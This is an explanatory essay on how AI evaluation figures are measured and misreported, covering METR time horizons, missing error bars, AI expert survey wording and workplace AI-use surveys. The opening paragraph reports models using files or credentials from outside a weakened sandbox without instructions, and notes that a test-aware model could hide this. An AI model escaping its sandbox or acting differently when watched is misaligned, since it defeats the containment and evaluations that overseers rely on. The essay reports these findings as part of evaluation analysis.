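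The Help Net Security headline and 凤凰网's, which announced a clear rise in successful sandbox escapes by leading models, also seem to contradict each other, but both are accurate because they report different measurements. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a weakened sandbox, apparently without instructions to do so. The rate was 3.1%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. AISI measured how often the model succeeded when told to escape. Evaluation awareness casts much more doubt on the 3.1% than on AISI's result, because a model that detects signs of a test can easily avoid using outside files or credentials, but it can't fake a successful escape.

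### Why launch charts have no error bars

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a chart comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of its rivals. These charts often have no error bars, and *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (March 2025) noted that system cards generally lacked them too. It quotes a comment that Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee, left on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Sanders wrote that "internally we of course measure error bars", and blamed their absence from public results on bad convention, laziness and the need to write for a worldwide audience.

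Sanders also had a technical reason, that it isn't obvious what to count. In his example, a test has 150 questions across three topics, and one trained model answers each question ten times. If the model scores 80%, the interval is ±2 points when all 1,500 answers are independent, but ±6 when the ten answers to each question are always the same. Three topics are too few to estimate well how the score would vary on others, and with one trained model there is no way to estimate how much a second training run would have changed the result. Gelman's suggestion, to repeat the work from different starting points, captures only part of the uncertainty, as he acknowledges.

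This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't justify omitting the intervals. Miller's formulas had dealt with the usual case a few months earlier, and a line under the chart could explain what the bars include. A wide audience is a better reason to keep a chart simple, but a company could still put the intervals in the system card, whose readers are mostly specialists.

Companies have a competitive incentive to leave out error bars, which would make a 2-point lead over a rival look much less impressive. Sanders didn't mention competition, and he may be right that it isn't a conscious motive. The convention can survive without anyone deciding to hide anything, because no company gains by being the first to abandon it.

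Secrecy is a more convincing reason for other omissions. A developer may sensibly withhold test questions about biological weapons or the weak points of its monitoring, and Anthropic's worry about helping other developers could justify leaving out details of how it trains models. An interval around a benchmark score reveals none of this. Sanders was speaking only for himself, but if he is right, OpenAI could add error bars to its charts without running new tests.

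## METR's time horizon followed from test to headline

METR's best-known chart plots each model's time horizon, measured in human working time and usually at a 50% success rate. METR publishes a 95% interval with these numbers, while companies' launch charts often lack error bars. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published its data, code and corrections, along with a list of common misreadings. So if a reader never hears a caveat about a time horizon, someone other than METR most likely dropped it.

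### From a stopwatch to a curve

For most of 2026, METR used 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

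The AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff also look for runs in which the model satisfied the marking program without really doing the task. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones. For a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is:

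P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and the slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely, giving less weight to each task that has many close relatives in the suite. Setting the left side to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

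METR estimates h at 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. With an illustrative slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 289 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 29 minutes. A slope of 0.8 would make it 51 minutes, so the 80% figure depends heavily on the slope. METR's figures for the next model, Opus 4.6, imply a slope very close to 0.6.

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, although people often read the horizon as a limit, with success below it and failure above it. With the same numbers, Opus 4.5 would complete 72% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks. A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results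 on the rest.

### Why the intervals widened

METR calculates its intervals with a three-level bootstrap. It resamples task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits a new curve to each sample. Resampling whole families keeps related tasks together, which stops the interval from being too narrow.

For Opus 4.5 the interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper bound is about 11 times the lower bound. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Earlier intervals had extended about a factor of two in each direction.

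Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, was harder still to measure, with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones and that METR more often has to guess how long the long ones take people. Opus 4.6 was also close to passing everything. If a bootstrap draw leaves out most of the long tasks the model failed, few failures remain to pull the curve down, and the 50% point can land far beyond the longest task. The upper limit can therefore be 66 hours even though no task in the suite is over 30 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

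*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post by critics of the chart, argues that the intervals are too wide to be useful. Its example is GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart, whose intervals overlap substantially although the newer model was obviously more capable. But an overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, and Kwa notes that comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the separate intervals imply. The published intervals can't show this because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. Kwa still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best, so the critics are right about small gaps.

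### A correction and some judgement calls

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Alexander Barry explains in an analysis for METR that the software maximised the fit to the data minus a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve spreads the drop in success rate over a wider range of task lengths, which raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models and lowered the 80% horizon for models in general. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to just under 12 hours.

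The change of two and a half hours was tiny compared with the interval, so only people who had quoted "14.5 hours" without its interval had much to correct.

Barry went on to test other choices that METR could reasonably have made. Most of them shortened the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6:

| Choice | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a pass | about 9 h |
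| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors in lengths | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, extra passes surprisingly made the model look worse. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so fitting them flattens the curve and moves the 50% point to the right. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, the 50% horizon drops and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours.

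Leaving out the 34 public tasks lowers the time horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of a few research tasks from RE-Bench. On four of these, Opus 4.5 passed 0% to 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. The improvement therefore looks real, but a few tasks account for nearly five hours of the time horizon.

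The adjustment for task lengths is the most speculative. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are more likely to have had their lengths overestimated, which exaggerates the horizons of the best models. To estimate this effect, Barry added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

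Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That is fair for each choice alone, but the last row of the table is right at the bottom of the interval, and three of the other curves Barry tried on the private tasks gave about 5 hours 10 minutes, 5 hours 13 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. Nearly all of the specific doubts Barry could measure suggest a lower estimate, so it is probably a mistake to treat 5.3 and 66 hours as equally serious possibilities.

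Other choices would lengthen the horizon, though. METR ignores people's failed attempts because they often failed for irrelevant reasons. If METR instead counted a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours, its estimates of task length would rise, and so would the horizons.

### What holds up under reanalysis

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The two Berkeley statisticians estimated the relationship from the data, using all 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found a nearly straight line with one flat stretch, from about 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30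 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version did, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Bootstrapping can't reveal this, because it fits the same kind of curve to every resample. GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, is in the flat stretch, which may partly explain why the chart separates it so poorly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the strongest models, the choice of curve made almost no difference.

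Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that isn't measured in minutes. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. The chart is therefore a good guide to which models are more capable and by how much, but "15 minutes" may not mean what it appears to. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

METR's calculation treats the time people need for each task as known, even though 29% of the tasks have only an expert's estimate. A November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounted for the uncertainty in these times, which widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3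 in either direction. The doubling time, which is how long the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every version.

If every estimated task length is double the true length, every horizon is doubled too, and the trend line moves up without changing its slope. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the slope.

METR's estimates may contain such an error, since most of its longer tasks have no human completion times. If the chart shows horizons doubling ten times in 70 months, but the last horizon is twice too high, there were really nine doublings, and the doubling time rises only from 7 months to 7.8. If the chart shows four doublings in the last 16 months, the same error leaves three, and the doubling time rises from 4 months to 5.3. The long-run trend is therefore much more reliable than any claim that progress has recently sped up. One version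 of this problem is that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

Some evidence from METR's own updates is also reassuring. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task set and different software in January, it recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and the new figures were generally inside the old intervals. The two sets share many tasks, so this was a fairly weak test.

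### Into reviews and the news

The International AI Safety Report 2026 tells policymakers, in its key developments, that AI agents can reliably complete some tasks that would take a person "about half an hour". Newspaper readers at the time might have seen a figure of nearly five hours for the best model. Both figures can come from the same curve, because half an hour fits the horizon at an 80% success rate and five hours is the horizon at 50%. Without the success rates, the figures seem to disagree by a factor of ten.

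The report's choice is the more cautious one, and "some" limits the claim. But "reliably" is generous for an 80% success rate, which means failing one task in five. The sentence also gives no range. Barry found that reasonable alternative curves raise recent 80% horizons by up to 100%, so the half hour could be an hour. Kwa calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought", so policymakers got the safer-sounding number even though METR had put less work into it.

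Most of the misreadings on Kwa's list are about what the number means, not how precise it is. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for five hours, because the horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and the AI is usually much faster. It also doesn't mean that a company can hand over every task shorter than five hours, because some work needs a success rate above 98%. With a slope of 0.6, the formula would put the 98% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 26 seconds, although nobody should trust the curve at such a high success rate.

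The number doesn't carry over to other kinds of work either. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a website's maths problems, treats its horizons as specific to one benchmark and notes that they also depend on the people chosen for comparison.

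METR's tasks are also self-contained, and the people it times have no background knowledge of them. A two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

Kwa predicted that other people would strip out the caveats, and some already had. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus observed that METR's original paper never claimed its results applied to tasks in general, but posts on social media did. None of the posts he saw mentioned that a graph of software tasks might not apply to other kinds of thinking. He doesn't give a count, and people share the most excited posts most widely, so his observation shows that people dropped the caveat but not how often.

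Longer articles have conveyed the caveats better. In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx of METR told its reporter, Grace Huckins, that people were "reading too much into the graph". The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) explained that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely an AI takeover is, and that the tasks are limited to programming and AI research. The journalist Derek Thompson listed major misunderstandings, but put the full analysis behind a paywall, while the chart is free to view.

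Copying also introduces errors unrelated to intervals. A table in Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* lists 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 as "Measured" and about 3 hours 30 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "Estimated", although METR had measured the latter in November 2025. The last row is a "Projected" five hours. The labels help, but a reader could easily mistake the three kinds of number for one series.

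Cotra revised her forecast without dropping the caveats. In January 2026 she had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After the result for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts much too conservative, but she also printed the full interval and said that she didn't take "12 hours" literally. The result on its own is weak evidence of how big the jump was, because the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, is barely above the previous model's 4 hours 49 minutes. Her response was still reasonable, because the result fits a trend based on many models, and her forecast depended on that trend.

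### Horizons on real work

Other critics think the tasks are the main problem. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that they are contrived and that METR timed a very small, biased group of its own peers. METR partly agrees, acknowledging that its tasks are cleaner than real work, that AI does worse on messy tasks, and that its human times are probably too long because the people it timed lacked context. The choice of people affects the trend less than it affects any single horizon, for the same reason that ErnestScribbler's doubling times barely changed.

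The writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons and compared these with the companies' internal figures. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the strongest model available on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which would put the horizon on real work at about 12 minutes.

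METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours. The figure is well beyond the 16 hours at which METR declared its own measurements unreliable, and some of the gap may come from the conversion. Naam answers this objection and others in an addendum. One of the others is that benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but employees may well give an AI a request that can't succeed.

By the formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 29 minutes. If 10% of requests are impossible, the model needs to pass 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to 9 minutes. If about 18% are impossible, it falls to under a minute, a 33-fold drop from the original 29. At 20%, the model can never reach 80%, however good it is. Nobody has published how common impossible requests are, so this doesn't prove that they explain Naam's gap. But it shows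 that an 80% horizon from real work is very sensitive to them, and a comparison at 50% would tell us more.

Even so, Naam is probably right that horizons on real work are much shorter. METR had said to expect differences of several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. The evidence contradicts predictions, based on the chart, of when AI will do months of real research unaided. Naam mostly criticises those predictions and correctly describes METR's figure as benchmark performance. But in the title, which is all that many people will read, Naam says that the charts are wrong.

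### The update of 20 November 2026

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has a caveat in the second half of its title, which adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes a section of robustness checks, and appendices on how METR estimated the difficulty of the tasks and on diagnostics for the time horizon. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, which should help with the lack of long tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may not follow the same straight line, and that only a check like theirs would show whether they do.

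The update also covers work that a program can't mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR describes the results in words, not hours. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but METR's staff didn't find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. A verbal scale suits such thin evidence because a figure in hours would suggest more precision than METR has.

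Newsroom America's story summarises MIT Technology Review's follow-up article, so its readers are at least two steps from METR. It keeps the split between checkable work and judgement and mentions that people often misread the original chart. Two days later, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) took its headline figure from another outlet, The Information, which had reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week. The full headline includes one important caveat, that AI "still fails the judgment test", but omits the success rate. If the week is a 50% horizon, as METR's main figure usually is, the model would fail half of such tasks, and with a slope of 0.6 its 80% horizon would be about four hours. The article's summary also states that no model cleared the bar on judgement, which is hard to reconcile with "borderline above".

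Both stories state that METR's original chart showed task lengths doubling every four months, a mistake that matters more than a missing interval. The original estimate was about seven months, and four was a later estimate of the faster recent pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, gives separate growth rates of about 3 times a year before 2024 and about 10 times a year since. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11, and doubling every four months by 64. Faisal also reports a current doubling time of about 3.6 months. A reader who sees four months followed by 3.6 would think the pace of progress has hardly changed since the first chart, when by METR's estimates it has roughly doubled.

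## How question wording gets lost in surveys and forecasts

A survey result is hard to interpret without the wording of its question, just as a time horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate. Rewording a question to AI researchers has moved their answers by decades, while rewording a prompt can move a language model's score by several points.

The best-known case is a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. The group wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported two dates for what looks like nearly the same event. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every human task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every human job by 2116.

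### Tasks and jobs

The first question defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines doing "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second defined "full automation of labor" as when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than workers. Both questions included an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption. The two forecast dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close, because jobs consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

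Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but the questions differed in other ways too. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the job question, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date. The gap was over sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds as well, so it isn't a fluke. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 round, put the 50% date for full automation 122 years away.

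A writer who shortens "every task" to "most work" could also misstate a forecast by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance of automating 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and the same chance of automating 99% within 50 years.

### Years and probabilities

AI Impacts also asked each timing question in two formats. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The other half gave the chance that the event would happen within set periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for the task question.

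Asking for a year and asking for a probability produced different forecasts, though the two formats should give the same one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw medians. People asked for a year typically put a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks 20 years away. People asked for a probability typically gave 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers within each format, they got 17 years (2040) from the year format and 34 years (2057) from the probability format. Their published forecast of 2047 blends the two.

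To make that blend, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities. They used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve climbs from 0% towards 100% and has two adjustable parameters. Then they averaged the heights of all the curves at each year:

F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is the chance that respondent i gives to the event happening by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year when the average, F, reaches 50%. Three people who all say 50% produce the same average as three who say 5%, 50% and 95%, so the date doesn't show how far respondents agree.

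A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers, so fitting one can change them. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that match every answer exactly and found that the combined result hardly changed. Averaging the curves matters more. In Adamczewski's reproduction, the average curve for jobs doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents' curves stay near zero for centuries and lower the mean.

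The published charts have 95% confidence bands, but these are easy to misread, as Grace and colleagues warn in a caption. The bands show how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion, and they are narrow because the sample is large. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

Adamczewski would rather pool the task and job answers and report two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The fuller version adds that the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. This is much better than reporting one date, but pooling hides the difference between the task and job answers, which is one of the survey's most important findings. The shortest version that Adamczewski suggests, that full automation will "most likely" become feasible between 2048 and 2103, also loses the probabilities,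 so readers can't tell that there is a 40% chance of it falling outside that range.

### The extinction questions

Respondents also estimated the chance of a catastrophe. Everyone got the last question in this table, and nearly everyone got one of the other three, chosen at random.

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
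| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Chance that high-level machine intelligence, assuming it exists, is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability should be no higher than the first, but its median is twice as high. Respondents tend to give round numbers, though, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. The shares in the last column differ by 4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +9, so the difference could be due to chance. The 100-year limit lowered the share by 6 points, which is probably a real effect and makes sense.

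Wording changed the extinction answers much less than it changed the dates, but the answer format might matter far more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages. Among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

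AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. The reply is reasonable, but AI Impacts hasn't tried the "1 in X" format on its own respondents, so nobody knows how they would answer.

AI Impacts accepts in its FAQ that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Three of the questions also covered permanent disempowerment, and some respondents wrote that they were thinking of other disasters.

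The 15% response rate, which critics often mention, probably doesn't explain the median of 5%. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median as everyone else, so the remaining possible source of bias is sceptics who refused to take part. In a tiny follow-up for the 2024 round, two of 12 people who declined gave reasons connected with their opinions, and AI Impacts suggests that such people might be about 10% of non-respondents. On the last question in the table, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If a tenth of non-respondents would have answered below 5% and the rest would have answered like the respondents, the share would fall to 53% and the median would still be 5%. Even so, "half of the researchers who answered" is more accurate than "half of AI researchers".

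### From the paper to the news

Academics who cite a date from the survey mostly give only one of the two. Of the 20 articles Adamczewski looked at that cited the 2024 preprint, seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the task date, one gave both, and none gave only the job date. Seven articles are a small sample, but the preference for the task date is clear enough. The surveyors didn't cause this, since both dates are in the paper's abstract and AI Impacts noted in its own short summary that the two questions "got very different answers".

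PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* appeared in October 2025, when a journal published the paper. The article gives both dates, 2047 and 2116, and the number of respondents. It leaves out the response rate, the two question formats, the disagreement about dates and the fact that the answers were two years old. It also wrongly attributes the 2116 date to a long lag between "technical feasibility and societal transformation", when both questions were about feasibility. This explanation makes the results look consistent, so readers have no reason to suspect that the question wording caused the gap between the dates.

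Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* did better. It kept the words about disempowerment and mentioned that about 20,000 researchers were invited, which is enough to work out the response rate. It didn't describe the different versions of the question, and all it reported about the spread of answers was that half of respondents answered 5% or more. The subheading says the survey "may have been biased", but the headline omits the "may".

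The article quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part partly because respondents had to assume in some questions that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The last question in the table does include that assumption, but the other three don't, and their medians were just as high or higher.

Other outlets copied a number correctly but changed its meaning. Computerworld Norway's *AI pros are increasingly uneasy* reported that "10% fear" machines could surpass people at all tasks within three years. That figure was the average probability respondents gave, which could mean that one in ten was certain or that all of them thought it unlikely. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* replaced "every task" with the 39 sample tasks in the survey, most of which respondents expected within ten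 years. IFLScience kept the phrase "depending on how we asked" but called the 5% a mean, although the mean on the last question in the table was 9%.

The organisation that runs a survey can make this kind of mistake too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute published as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would have given the same answer. The same critique pointed out the error in November 2025, and the institute then corrected the wording in its report.

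AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, and in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Anyone who cites the 2047 estimate in late 2026 is citing opinions from three years earlier.

### How many people use AI at work

Question wording also gets lost in surveys of current AI use. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports, citing Census Bureau figures, that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Gallup reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily.

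These figures can all be right, because one survey counts businesses and the other counts people. In an economy with 75 businesses of four workers each and 25 of 100 workers each, where only the larger ones use AI, a quarter of businesses would use it. But the larger businesses would employ 2,500 of the 2,800 workers. If 59% of their staff used AI a few times a year and 18% used it daily, the shares of all workers would be 53% and 16%.

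Employees can also use AI without their employer adopting it. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) describes Gallup's February survey of 23,717 employees. Half used AI at least a few times a year, but only 41% reported that their organisation had adopted it. So at least 9% of the employees used AI even though, as far as they knew, their organisation hadn't adopted it.

Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) covered the same survey. Its full headline gives the 28% who used AI at least weekly, but omits that the "half" includes people who used it only a few times a year. Only 13% used it daily, so a software company that read "use" as "use daily" would overestimate its market almost fourfold.

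The headline also reports 65% of people "feeling positive" about AI's effect on productivity. Gallup's 65% figure for May covers only employees whose organisations have implemented AI. If the February figure was calculated the same way, it comes to 65% of 41%, or about 27% of all employees.

A short report can keep this information. In *How Americans are using AI at work*, an Associated Press story about Gallup's previous survey, O'Brien and Sanders (2026) gave the daily, weekly and yearly figures in two sentences and explained what "frequently" meant.

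### Is one median still useful?

A single median is fine for some purposes. For example, a median of 5% among thousands of researchers is enough to show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, and 3% or 10% from a better question would show the same. Grace and colleagues also note that averages of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate.

Medians also help track opinion, because the effect of a question's wording should partly cancel when people answer the same question again. Between 2022 and 2023, the task date moved from 2060 to 2047 and the job date from 2164 to 2116, so researchers almost certainly came to expect faster progress. But the effect doesn't cancel reliably, since between 2016 and 2022 the task date moved one year earlier while the job date moved 28 years later.

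When asked about all jobs, one large group of respondents gave a probability near zero for 2100 and another large group gave one near 100%. The median date therefore describes few respondents' views, and it is least useful to someone who needs to plan around it.

But keeping all the wording and the spread wouldn't make a forecast accurate. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records on other subjects, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

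The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best score on a difficult coding benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. When the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a model had already scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's questions, although the questions change and later sets may be harder.

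But forecasters don't always predict progress too late. About six years after the 2016 survey, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the survey's predictions for specific milestones and judged them "just right" overall. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Todd's result is a good reason to suspect that 2047 is too late, but nobody can check that forecast yet. Even if machines could do every task by 2027, the survey wouldn't strictly be wrong, because it gave that a 10% chance.

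A single number like Todd's 32% can be far off without showing whether the forecaster was overconfident. A 90% range of 10% to 95% around that number would have allowed for the actual result, but a range of 25% to 40% would not. Carlini (2025) asked people for 90% ranges on questions about AI in 2027, such as how many human contestants the best system would beat in a programming contest. On that question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall within more than half of them. A journalist who reported the full ranges would still have given readers far too much confidence in them.

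## International reviews compared with the studies they cite

A minister who reads a review of more than a thousand sources can't check each one, and has to trust the reviewers' judgement of the evidence. Climate scientists and medical researchers have formal systems for reporting that judgement to readers. Two major international reviews of AI don't use such a system, and some of their summary statements don't match the sources they cite.

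### Ratings in climate science and medicine

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, asks its authors to judge two things, confidence and likelihood. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high", and authors base it on the strength of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how far the evidence agrees (low, medium or high). Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, expressed in words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Authors normally use these words only when their confidence is high, and otherwise have to state how confident they are.

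In 2021 the IPCC estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would "very likely" eventually warm the world by 2°C to 5°C. It had high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one. Giving the range alone would have hidden that difference, which matters to anyone planning for the worst case. IPCC summaries also cite the chapter sections behind their main statements, and governments approve each summary line by line with the scientists present.

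Medical reviewers often use GRADE, which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one or two levels for any of five reasons:

- risk of bias, when flaws in a study's design may have distorted the result
- inconsistency, when studies disagree and nobody can explain why
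- indirectness, when the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question
- imprecision, when the studies are small or the interval is wide
- publication bias, when unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished

They can also raise a rating, for example when an effect is very large. Each outcome gets its own rating, so the evidence on one drug may be rated high for pain relief and very low for a rare side effect.

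### An AI finding rated the medical way

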